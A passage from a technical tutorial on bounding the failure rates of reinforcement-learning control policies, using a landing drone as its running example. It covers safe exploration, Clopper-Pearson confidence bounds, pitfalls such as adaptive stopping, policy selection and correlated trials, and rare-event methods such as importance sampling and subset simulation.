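It also helps to know the mixing time, roughly how long a system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Perez and colleagues use a related quantity, the recurrence time. After that many steps, a run has very probably entered a group of states it will never leave and visited each of them twice, so its long-run outcome can be determined. If cutting runs off at this length misclassifies at most 1% of them, 18,445 runs are enough to estimate a fixed policy's success probability to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. But the runs may have to be extremely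 long. For ten states and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the paper's general upper bound on the recurrence time is about a trillion steps.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns to reach a target state without this knowledge, but with no deadline for success. In stage $k$, the algorithm guesses that the smallest transition probability is $2^{-k}$ and collects enough data to keep both its tolerance and its error probability at $2^{-k}$, provided the guess is low enough. The guess is low enough from some stage onwards. The error probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages go wrong, and the algorithm eventually returns only optimal policies.

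The algorithm cannot detect when its policy has become optimal, because that depends on the unknown transition probabilities. An engineer who stops after stage 20 may have an optimal policy, but has no guarantee of it. In tests on nine benchmarks, the success rate of the learned policies settled at stage 2 in the median case. On one of these benchmarks, the computed bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16, so a good policy can appear long before there is evidence that it is good. An optimal policy is also only the best achievable, and in another benchmark even that policy reaches the target with probability 0.

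### Learning which actions are fatal

A learner that trains on the real drone must also discover what its commands do. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no way to tell which is which. Whatever rule it uses for its first choice, it will pick the bad action at least half the time in at least one version of the problem. Declining both actions helps only if the learner already knows that declining is safe.

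Much of the theory of exploration avoids this problem by assuming that a learner can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems violate this assumption. A robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover by itself after a crash. They considered requiring that the helicopter be able to return to its starting state with probability 1, but rejected this as too restrictive because there is almost always some very unlikely sequence of events that would break the machine. Their method instead lets the user choose the minimum probability of being able to return.

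Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a harsher result for agents that are guaranteed to become optimal eventually in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so with probability 1, any given event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to it. The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal reward forever. It does not apply to a frozen policy or to a learner with a more modest aim.

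Access to a human mentor can replace some prior knowledge. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the learner can ask a mentor what to do. In the worst case, a learner whose requests become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would never cause one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known and sufficiently simple class, the learner's risk beyond the mentor's and its rate of requests can both shrink to zero.

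Giving an agent a safe way to do nothing also helps, but it does not always make a guarantee possible. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either follow an existing policy or abstain, which is always safe. The agent learns nothing about what the policy would have done when it abstains. If every situation is far from those in which the policy is known to work, no algorithm can guarantee good results, because following the policy risks disaster and abstaining may give up everything the policy could have achieved.

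Learning without a single safety violation requires stronger assumptions. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, call safe exploration "almost impossible" when the environment is completely unknown. Their method starts with a rough model that lists possible next states for each state and action, and each list must include the true next state. The learner stays where even the worst listed outcome is safe, and uses what it observes there to shorten the lists and enlarge the safe region. They show that this enlargement also depends on continuity, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar effects. Without continuity, the learner cannot use data from inside the region to infer anything about what lies outside. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) likewise assumes a known bound on the complexity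 of the unknown dynamics.

Safety can sometimes be guaranteed with only a little knowledge of how a system works. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, prove that if a system's motion without control is unknown, no policy that sees only the present state can rule out safety violations. An arbitrarily short record of recent motion is enough to rule them out if the designer knows in which directions the controls act and has bounds on their strength. For a bicycle, the designer must know, among other things, that steering left turns it left. The result applies to systems without random noise, and in practice the motors must be strong enough to make the required corrections.

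Teams can avoid dangerous exploration by training in a simulator, where crashes do no real damage. The learner can then try every command, but it encounters only the fatal outcomes that the simulator's designers included.

### When certainty is available

Success can be guaranteed if the model is known and every case is checked. Dash's exhaustive test of policies on the 8-by-8 grid is a simple example.

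Proofs can also cover infinitely many states and gusts. Take the hovering drone again, but suppose that no push ever exceeds 1 metre. If the drone is at most 2 metres from the centre, then after the next step

$$|x_{t+1}| \le 0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2.$$

It therefore never leaves the corridor, even if every gust is as bad as possible. Control engineers call such a region robustly invariant. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) notes that safety for all time is achievable only if disturbances, such as these gusts, are bounded. In the systems that *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* covers, accepting a lower probability of staying safe forever does not remove the need for a robustly invariant region, because without one that probability is zero from every start state.

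Other properties hold with probability 1 even though individual attempts can fail. Suppose each landing attempt takes 50 steps and succeeds with probability 0.2, and the drone otherwise returns safely to its hover. If it can keep trying forever, it eventually lands with probability 1. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that in a finite model, whether a policy can achieve a goal with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. The drone would also eventually land with probability 1 if each attempt succeeded with probability 0.9.

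But if the model omits a one-in-a-million chance of a crash on each attempt, the true probability of eventually landing is less than 1. A guarantee of eventual landing is also of limited use because the drone's battery limits how long it can keep trying. In 200 steps the drone has time for four attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%. The section on certificate functions explains how to prove statements with probability 1 for larger models.

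All these proofs concern a model, and small errors in it can invalidate them. If the policy reduces the drone's distance to 60% instead of 50% at each step, a drone at the edge of the corridor can end up 2.2 metres from the centre. A single push of 1.2 metres can have the same effect. If the 1-metre limit comes from wind records, the two-worlds argument also applies to it, since 10,000 recorded pushes would miss a one-in-10,000 gust 37% of the time. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) estimates the limit on disturbances from data. At any single state, that limit is correct only with a stated probability, so the guarantee for the real system is also probabilistic.

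A proof of this kind can still provide a useful bound. If the drone never fails while the assumptions hold, then

$$p \le \Pr(\text{an assumption fails during the landing}).$$

If an engineer can show that the assumptions fail in at most 1 in 10,000 landings, then the failure rate is at most a tenth of the drone's target. If that figure comes from a sample of weather and flight data, it is also a confidence bound, with its own $\delta$.

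## Bounding the failure rate by running the policy

To bound $p$, the engineer runs the policy many times, counts the failures and calculates the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the count. The calculation takes a few lines. Most invalid bounds come from how a team collects or selects its data.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the policy and everything else that affects how it acts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, points out that changing the control rate or the history of observations given to the policy already changes the system under test.
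2. Write down what counts as a failure.
3. Choose the target $\varepsilon$ and the allowed error probability $\delta$.
4. Fix the number of episodes $n$.
5. For each episode, draw the start state, the wind and every other condition afresh and independently from the operating conditions.
6. Run all $n$ episodes and count the failures $k$.
7. Calculate the upper confidence bound $U$ and accept the policy if $U \le \varepsilon$.

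The first four steps must come before the first test flight. If the episodes are independent and follow the same distribution, each one fails with the same probability $p$. The number of failures $k$ then follows the binomial distribution, however complicated the network or the aerodynamics. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) stress in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* that such bounds depend only on the results of the runs and on $\delta$.

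### When no episode fails

Suppose the drone's true failure rate is above $\varepsilon$. Landings succeed independently, so the probability of $n$ clean landings in a row is $(1-p)^n$, which is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If the team picks $n$ so that

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)},$$

then a policy that misses the target has at most a probability $\delta$ of completing the campaign without a failure. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the fraction is 2,994.2, so 2,995 clean landings are enough. At 20 seconds each, they take just under 17 hours of flight.

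Solving the same equation for the failure rate gives the bound that $n$ clean episodes support:

$$U = 1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is almost exactly 3, so $U \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean landings the bound is about 1%, and with 3,000 it is about 0.1%. A bound of one in a million would take about 3 million clean landings, or nearly two years of uninterrupted flight. The next section describes methods for failure rates that small.

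Tests of physical robots are often far smaller. *Physical AI* gives the example of 20 successes in 20 trials, for which the lower end of the usual two-sided 95% interval is a success rate of 83.2%, so the failure rate could still be almost 17%. A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Someone who needs only an upper bound on the failure rate can allow the full 5% at that end, which lowers the bound to 13.9%. For the drone, a 2.5% chance of error would require 3,688 landings, almost 700 more than a 5% chance requires.

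The zero-failure test needs relatively few runs, but it rejects many good policies. A drone that fails once in 2,000 landings fails half as often as the target allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 landings without a failure. A drone that fails once in 10,000 landings has a 74% chance of passing.

### When some episodes fail

The same reasoning works for any count. For each candidate failure rate $q$, calculate how likely a policy with that rate would be to produce $k$ failures or fewer. If this probability is below $\delta$, the data rule the candidate out. The largest candidate that survives is the upper bound of Clopper and Pearson, who published the method in 1934. For $k < n$, it solves

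$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} U^j (1-U)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The bound $U$ is wrong only if the true failure rate $p$ is above it. This happens only when $k$ is so low that a policy with failure rate $p$ would have $k$ or fewer failures in $n$ runs with probability below $\delta$, so the chance of a wrong bound is also below $\delta$. Statistical software can compute $U$ directly as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. For $k = 0$, the equation for $U$ reduces to the zero-failure bound, $(1-U)^n = \delta$.

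For the drone's target, the method gives these campaign sizes:

| Failures | Landings needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 0 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 0.021% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 0.032% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 0.039% |
| 5 | 10,511 | 0.048% |
| 10 | 16,959 | 0.059% |

The first failure adds 1,747 landings to the campaign, and each later one adds somewhat fewer. Even with ten failures, the observed rate has to stay well below the target of 0.1%. A good policy is more likely to pass a larger planned campaign. The drone that fails once in 2,000 landings has a 77% chance of at most ten failures in 16,959 landings, compared with a 22% chance of passing the short campaign. A team that expects its policy to be only slightly better than the target should therefore plan from the start for a campaign that allows some failures.

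Because the number of failures is always a whole number, the probability that the bound is wrong is usually somewhat below $\delta$. Vincent and colleagues note that no method of this kind can give a tighter bound without adding randomness. They tested the guarantee on a simulated four-legged robot by calculating a bound for each of 1,000 batches of 100 episodes, with $\delta = 0.2$. The bound held in at least 80% of the batches, as the theory requires.

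### Other formulas for the same data

Hoeffding's inequality is a popular alternative because it fits on one line:

$$U = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The formula is valid, but when failures are rare it requires far more landings than necessary. With $k = 0$, the square root falls to 0.001 only after about 1.5 million landings, 500 times as many as the exact method needs. The inequality assumes only that each result lies between 0 and 1, so it must hold even for results as variable as fair coin tosses. Results that are nearly always 0 vary much less, and the exact method uses this to give a tighter bound.

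The normal approximation errs in the opposite direction, giving a bound that can be too low. It estimates the failure rate as $\hat p = k/n$ and adds a multiple of the standard error, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. When $k = 0$, the standard error is zero, so the upper bound on the failure rate is zero even after a single landing. With one failure, the 95% bound meets the target after 2,645 landings instead of 4,742. A drone that fails in just over 1 landing in 1,000 would pass that test about 26% of the time. GS and colleagues reject the approximation for this reason.

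The Wilson interval is a common fix that does not shrink to zero width when every trial succeeds. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim et al., 2026) uses it for a system that generates robot policies automatically, where each trial is a separate training run. With ten successes in ten trials, the interval for the success rate runs from 72% to 100%. The Wilson interval is still an approximation. Under its one-sided version, the drone would pass after 2,703 landings without a failure, but a policy with a failure rate just over the target would then have a 6.7% chance of passing instead of 5%.

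A Bayesian would treat $p$ itself as uncertain and start from a prior distribution. With a uniform prior, which considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the probability of meeting the target after $n$ clean landings is

$$\Pr(p \le \varepsilon \mid k = 0) = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^{n+1}.$$

With a uniform prior, the probability that the drone fails in at most 1 landing in 1,000 reaches 95% after 2,994 landings without a failure, one fewer than before. Many people mistakenly interpret a 95% confidence level as this kind of probability. The result depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on failure rates near 0 and 1 and reaches 95% after only about 1,920 clean landings. Before anyone has flown the drone, the uniform prior gives a 50% chance that it fails more than half its landings, which few engineers would believe. Anyone reporting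 a Bayesian bound should therefore say which prior they used and why.

### A complete campaign: CORE-RL

GS and colleagues carried out this procedure on a large scale in October 2026. Their three simulated tasks required a four-legged robot to walk without exceeding a speed limit, and a point-shaped robot and a car to reach goals while avoiding hazards. For each task they trained four policies, with PPO, TRPO, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag. They ran every policy for 10,000 episodes under each condition, with new start states and noise for each episode. A policy passed if the Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure rate was at most 5%, at 90% confidence.

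45 episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 90% confidence, that a policy's failure rate is below 5%. With 10,000 episodes, the test can also judge policies that sometimes fail. Only two of the twelve policies passed without added noise. The table shows five of the twelve.

| Task and policy | Missed the goal | Exceeded the safety budget | Either | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
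| Walking robot, TRPO-Lag | 0.81% | 0.00% | 0.81% | 1.04% | accepted |
| Point robot, TRPO-Lag | 0.80% | 2.09% | 2.87% | 3.28% | accepted |
| Car, TRPO-Lag | 1.64% | 3.00% | 4.60% | 5.10% | rejected |
| Car, PPO-Lag | 10.10% | 3.74% | 13.69% | 14.49% | rejected |
| Car, PPO | 0.00% | 19.52% | 19.52% | 20.44% | rejected |

Some policies that would pass a test for one kind of failure fail when both kinds are counted together. The PPO car reached its goal in all 10,000 episodes, so it would have passed a test of task success alone, and PPO-Lag would have passed a test of safety alone. The TRPO-Lag car would have passed each test separately, with bounds of 1.95% on missed goals and 3.41% on safety violations. But its two kinds of failure happened almost entirely in different episodes, so its combined failure rate was nearly the sum of the two rates, and the combined bound was just above the limit.

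That rejection also depended on a correction for testing several conditions. GS and colleagues combined three levels of noise on the actions with three on the sensors, which made nine conditions, including one without noise. If each bound had a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the nine was wrong could be far higher. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by nine, which keeps that chance to at most 10% because the probability that any of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Without the correction, the TRPO-Lag car's bound would have been about 4.88%, and the policy would have passed.

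The same car passed when the simulator added noise to its actions. At noise levels of 5% and 10% of the action range, it failed in 4.44% and 4.35% of episodes, with bounds of 4.93% and 4.84%. The noise probably did not make the car safer. The differences from the 4.60% observed without noise are smaller than one would expect from chance alone, and the three bounds happen to fall on either side of the 5% limit. A rejection means that the data do not establish a failure rate of 5% or less, and the true rate may well be below 5%. If the observed rate had stayed at 4.60%, roughly 15,400 episodes would have been enough to accept the policy.

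Sensor noise at a level of 5% raised the failure rate of the TRPO-Lag car to 74%, and that of the accepted point-robot policy from 2.87% to 38.9%. A separate bound for each of the nine conditions is more useful here, because the failure rates differ too much for an average to describe any one condition well. The 90% confidence applies to the nine bounds for one policy and one type of noise, not to all twelve policies and every type of noise in the paper. Someone who used the results to pick the best policy would need a stronger correction.

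GS and colleagues also calculated lower bounds on the average reward, using Hoeffding's inequality. For the TRPO-Lag car, a measured average of 23.35 led to a guaranteed average of only −276.64. The bound is valid, but it is useless for judging a policy whose rewards are this small. The margin is proportional to the range of rewards that the calculation allows for. Here it is

$$20{,}000 \times \sqrt{\frac{\ln 90}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 300,$$

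where 20,000 is the range implied by the published numbers and 90 is 9 divided by 0.1. The same 300 points hardly matter for the walking robot, whose average fell from 2,881 to 2,581. To shrink the car's margin to 3 points would take 100 million episodes. A proof that rewards stay within a narrower range would help much more. Some known limit is unavoidable, because a rare and enormous loss that never appeared in the test could otherwise drag the average down to any value.

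### Stopping when the count looks good

The campaign sizes for the drone assume that the team chose $n$ in advance. Suppose instead that the team stops and accepts the policy if it has seen no failures after 2,995 landings, at most one after 4,742, at most two after 6,294, or at most three after 7,752. Each bound would be valid if the team had fixed that campaign size in advance, but this plan gives a bad policy four chances to pass. A drone that fails in just over 1 landing in 1,000 passes about 11% of the time, more than twice the stated 5%. If the team recalculated the bound after every landing and never stopped, the bound would be certain to fall below the true failure rate at some point.

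*AnyRank* (2026), which presents a method for ranking robot policies, links this kind of adaptive stopping to many common forms of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result looks significant). Adaptive stopping is hard to detect in the final data, because 4,742 landings with one failure look the same whether the team planned that number or stopped there after seeing the results. A dated test plan can show which happened, and a total that doesn't match any planned size is a warning sign.

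Stopping early to reject a policy doesn't increase the chance of accepting a bad one. If the plan allows no failures, the team can stop at the first one, so a drone that fails in 1% of landings is rejected after about 100 flights on average. To accept early, the simplest safe method is to plan the checks in advance and divide $\delta$ among them. With two checks at 2.5% each, the team can accept after 3,688 landings with no failures, or after 5,570 landings with at most one.

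A confidence sequence allows any number of checks. It is a series of bounds $U_1, U_2, \dots$ that all hold together with high probability:

$$\Pr(p \le U_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The team can then stop at any time, even if it does so because the latest bound looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple two-sided construction. The check after $n$ episodes has an error probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these probabilities sum to $\delta$ over all $n$. But the margins come from Hoeffding's inequality, so the drone would need about 19 million clean landings.

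A running score requires far fewer extra landings. Suppose the team hopes that its drone fails only once in 10,000 landings, and let $q = 0.0001$. The score starts at 1. The team multiplies it by $(1-q)/(1-\varepsilon)$ after each clean landing and by $q/\varepsilon$ after each failure. If the true failure rate is $\varepsilon$ or more, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The team can therefore accept the drone as soon as the score reaches $1/\delta = 20$. With no failures, this takes 3,327 landings, 11% more than the fixed plan. Each failure divides the score by ten, which adds about 2,560 landings.

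Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use a score of this kind to find out which of two robot policies is better. After each pair of trials, they multiply it by

$$1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the results of the new and the old policy on a scale from 0 to 1. The factor $\xi$ sets the size of the bet and may depend only on earlier trials. They applied the method to existing records of household tasks such as clearing a counter, with a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the new policy better. The table shows how many episodes it used for five simulated tasks and five tasks on real robots.

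| Setting | Fixed plan | Sequential, success or failure | Sequential, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,488 | 598 |
| Real robots | 500 | 388 | 286 |

A specialised sequential test for yes-or-no results needed fewer episodes than theirs, 1,280 in simulation and 376 on real robots. Giving partial credit saves more episodes, because recording that a robot completed five of six subtasks provides more information than recording only that it failed. These savings do not apply to a bound on $p$. The failure rate depends only on whether each landing failed, and no test that decides from those results alone can accept the drone at 95% confidence before 2,995 clean landings. A test that accepted sooner would too often pass a policy whose failure rate is just over the target.

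### Choosing the best of several policies

Suppose a team trains ten policies, flies each 2,995 times and deploys one that had no failures. If each policy fails in just over 1 landing in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the ten has no failures in testing is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. With 100 such policies, it is over 99%. Choosing the policy with the lowest bound therefore favours policies that were lucky in testing. The same problem arises when a team picks one of many saved versions from a single training run.

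The Bonferroni correction fixes this by dividing $\delta$ by ten. Each policy then has to pass at $\delta = 0.005$, which takes 5,296 clean landings. If the flights for each policy are independent of the others, the slightly weaker Šidák correction reduces this to 5,273. If the team flies all the policies through the same sequence of simulated winds, the Šidák correction does not apply, but the Bonferroni correction still does.

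Vincent and colleagues showed that selecting the lowest of several bounds raises the chance of error, using a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg to a target orientation. They prepared 20 fixed sequences of movements and ran each 30 times with random values for the egg's density and friction. From each set of 30 runs, they calculated an upper bound on the 70th percentile of the cost, which measured how far the egg was from its target. They then selected the sequence with the lowest bound. They allowed a 20% chance of error and repeated the selection 500 times. Without a correction, the selected bound was wrong more than 20% of the time. The Šidák correction, which reduced the allowed error for each sequence to about 1.1%, kept the error rate within the 20% limit.

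Selection affects a failure rate in the same way, although the experiment concerns a percentile of the cost and used movements that did not come from reinforcement learning. In the worst case, when all the candidates are equally good, the confidence in the uncorrected bound could fall to $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%.

Separating selection from testing often takes fewer landings. Testing ten policies with 5,296 landings each takes 52,960 landings. If the team picks a winner after 500 landings per policy and then tests only that policy with another 2,995, the total is 7,995, and the final bound requires no correction. The small first round may not find the best policy. According to *Physical AI*, it takes about 356 independent trials per policy to tell a success rate of 60% from one of 70%. A poor choice makes the policy more likely to fail the final test, but it does not invalidate the bound.

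Judging such a claim requires knowing how many policies the team tested and whether the data behind the bound also influenced which one they chose. If the chosen policy does clearly worse in new flights, selection is a likely cause.

### Episodes that are not independent

Suppose that on one day in 20, the wind comes from behind a hangar and the drone fails in 10% of landings. On all other days it never fails. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%, five times the target. A team flies 300 landings a day for ten days. There is a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) that none of the ten days has the bad wind, so that all 3,000 landings succeed and the drone passes. If each landing were on a separate, randomly chosen day, the chance of 3,000 landings without a failure would be about 3 in 10 million.

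*Physical AI* lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as causes of correlation between robot trials. In a simulator, repeated random seeds can also cause it. If the policy and the simulator are otherwise deterministic, 3,000 episodes from 100 different seeds include only 100 distinct episodes. Replaying the same 50 recorded days of wind 60 times each is only a little better, because winds missing from the records never appear.

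When a campaign has failures, dependence between landings may show up as clusters of failures on one day, with one battery or under one operator. A campaign without failures can't show such clusters, so a reviewer has to check from the design how many separate days, drones and setups the landings cover. Drawing all the conditions again for each episode removes the dependence. Where that is impractical, the team can treat each day as a single test, but this requires many days. It takes 59 days without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that failures occur on at most 5% of such days.

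### Changing the definition of failure

Suppose that one of the 2,995 landings ends with a foot of the drone on the rim of the pad. This counts as a failure, so the bound rises to 0.158%, which is above the 0.1% target. If the team then decides that the rim is part of the pad, the failure count returns to zero and the bound to 0.1%. The new definition may be more sensible, but the team chose it because of the result, so the 5% error probability no longer applies.

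The safety budget can have an even larger effect. GS and colleagues recalculated the bounds for the TRPO-Lag policies with different budgets. For the car under small worst-case disturbances, the upper bound averaged over nine conditions was 22.0% with a budget of 50, 5.15% with 100 and 2.3% with 250. Choosing the budget afterwards could therefore make the car look safe or unsafe.

Leaving out episodes does the same damage. If the radio link drops during a landing, and links also drop in normal operation, that landing belongs in the count. A team can safely exclude landings by a rule that was fixed beforehand and uses only information from before takeoff, such as a wind reading above the stated limit. To detect changes, a reviewer can compare the dated definition with the one in the final report, and the number of flights in the raw logs with $n$. These checks are often impossible for published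 robot experiments. *Physical AI* cites a critique which found that such experiments report trial counts, start conditions and success criteria inadequately.

### Averages that hide a bad region

Even when a campaign follows every rule, its bound applies to the average failure rate across start conditions, not to each condition separately. The drone that fails once in 20 landings in strong gusts still meets its target on average because gusts make up only 1% of landings. For the same reason, a campaign of 2,995 landings includes only about 30 in gusts. If all 30 succeed, they show only that the failure rate in gusts is at most 9.5%.

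The number of landings in each region should appear next to the overall bound because it shows the gap. If the claim also has to hold in gusts, the team needs to test the policy separately in gusts. Suppose the team divides the operating conditions into four wind ranges and wants a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 in each, with 95% confidence that all four bounds hold. Each range then gets an error probability of 1.25% and needs 4,380 landings without a failure, or 17,520 in total. The team has to define the ranges before it sees the results, and each bound is still an average over the conditions within its range.

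## Estimating failure rates too small for ordinary testing

A fleet that makes 146,000 landings a year needs a failure rate of about 1 in a million to keep crashes down to one every seven years. Suppose the drone really is that good, and the engineer wants to measure its failure rate $p = 10^{-6}$. With $n$ ordinary episodes, the relative standard error of the observed rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

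Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes 100 million landings, enough to expect 100 failures. That would take 63 years of continuous flight, or 23 days in a simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time. For a failure rate of one in a billion, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of runs needed at about 100 billion.

Rare-event simulation avoids most of this cost by making failures more frequent in the simulator and then correcting the result.

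### Importance sampling

Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of condition $x$, such as a gust, under the operating conditions. Importance sampling takes four steps:

1. Choose a different density $g$ under which the policy fails more often.
2. Run $n$ episodes with conditions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ drawn from $g$.
3. Give each episode the weight $w(x_i) = f(x_i)/g(x_i)$, called the likelihood ratio.
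4. Add up the weights of the failed episodes and divide by $n$.

With $c_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,c_i.$$

A condition that $g$ produces ten times too often counts a tenth as much. The estimate therefore equals $p$ on average, as long as $g$ can produce every condition under which the policy can fail.

Suppose that only one gust matters in each simulated landing. Its strength $x$, in standard deviations, follows the standard bell curve, and the drone fails if $x$ exceeds 4.75. The failure rate is then about $1.02 \times 10^{-6}$. The engineer instead draws gusts from a bell curve of the same width with its centre at 4.75, so that half of the landings fail. The weight is

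$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4.75)^2/2}} = e^{11.28 - 4.75x}.$$

A failure in a gust of 4.75 counts as 0.0000126 of a failure, and one in a gust of 5 counts as 0.0000038. Getting a 10% error now takes about 540 landings instead of 100 million.

Yang and colleagues split the error into two parts. If $r$ is the failure rate under $g$, and $v$ is the variance of the weights among failed episodes divided by their squared mean, then

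$$(\text{relative standard error})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{v}{r}\right).$$

In the example, $r = 0.5$ and $v \approx 2.2$, so the bracketed term is about 5.4. A good choice of $g$ makes failures common and gives them similar weights.

It is harder to keep the weights similar when an episode has many random inputs, because its weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Shifting each of 200 gusts by 0.3 standard deviations gives the logarithm of the weight a standard deviation of 4.2, or a factor of about 70 in the weight itself. Shifting only the gusts that matter for the failure keeps the weights closer together. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses such products to evaluate a policy for a four-legged robot that fails in about 3.6 of 10,000 episodes. Ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 episodes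 to produce 100 failures.

### A failure region that the sampler misses

Now suppose the drone also fails if the gust is below −4.75, meaning an equally strong gust from the other side. The true failure rate doubles to $2.03 \times 10^{-6}$. The engineer doesn't know about the second region and runs 10,000 landings with the same sampler. The sampler produces a gust below −4.75 about once in $10^{21}$ draws, so the estimate will again be about $1.02 \times 10^{-6}$, half the true rate, with a reported standard error of about 2%.

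The estimate is still correct on average. A gust of −4.75 would have a weight of about $5 \times 10^{14}$, and over enough campaigns such draws would make up for the missing half, but nobody could run that many. The true standard deviation of one weighted result is about 56,000, while the estimate from the 10,000 landings is 0.0000024. The engineer calculates the error bar from the same landings that missed the second region, so it can't reveal the mistake.

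In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) quote the statistician Art Owen, who called importance sampling "the hardest variance reduction method to use well". They study a similar two-sided case, with failures beyond 4 standard deviations. Automatic fitting can make the sampler so narrow that the estimate's variance is infinite. They prove that this variance is finite if every bell curve in the sampler has more than half the variance of the original distribution in every direction. They stress that finite variance doesn't guarantee a good estimate from a limited number of samples. The drone's sampler is as wide as the original distribution, so it meets their condition, but it still misses half the failures.

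An engineer who knows about both regions can draw half the gusts around 4.75 and half around −4.75, and calculate each weight from the combined density. About 540 landings are then enough again.

A more general precaution is the defensive mixture, which keeps a share of ordinary landings in the sample. If 10% of the draws come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how much one landing can distort the estimate. But 10,000 landings then include only about 1,000 ordinary ones, and the chance that any of these hits the small unknown region is about 0.1%. If one does, the estimate jumps to about 1 in 1,000, some 500 times the true rate.

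### The cross-entropy method

The ideal sampler would draw only failures, in the proportions in which they naturally occur. Every weight would then equal $p$, so a single episode would give $p$ exactly. But writing down this sampler's density requires knowing $p$, the quantity being estimated. The cross-entropy method therefore approximates the ideal density with the closest one in a simple family, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre.

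It needs a graded score that shows how close each episode came to failure. For the drone, this could be the touchdown speed divided by the limit. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, describe the idea as a sequence of increasingly rare intermediate failure regions. In the basic version, each round works as follows:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current sampler.
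2. Keep the "elite" episodes, for example the 10% that came closest to failure.
3. Weight them by their likelihood ratios and fit a new sampler to them.
4. Stop once the elite episodes are all failures. Then estimate $p$ from fresh episodes.

In the version of the example with one failure region, the gust itself can serve as the score. With large batches and a fixed width, the sampler's centre moves like this:

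| Round | Centre of the sampler | Gust that marks the elite | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 4.75 (failure) | 4.94 |

At 1,000 landings per round, the search takes 4,000 landings, although none of the first 1,000 is likely to fail.

The method can still miss a failure region. If the score rises only with gusts from one side, the sampler moves to that side. Even with a good score, a single bell curve is a poor fit for two distant regions. Gao and Karniadakis report that estimates can become highly unstable when failures form several clusters and nobody knows how many. Their version starts with about 20 components and removes the redundant ones as it goes. It also includes a component that produces extreme conditions more often, and gradually reduces that component's share.

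### Subset simulation

Subset simulation also approaches failure in stages, but it doesn't need a formula for the sampler. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. Let $F_1, \dots, F_6$ be nested events, each more severe than the one before, with $F_6$ being failure. Then

$$p = \Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots \Pr(F_6 \mid F_5).$$

If each factor is 0.1, the product is $10^{-6}$. For the drone with one failure region, the six levels are gusts above 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75.

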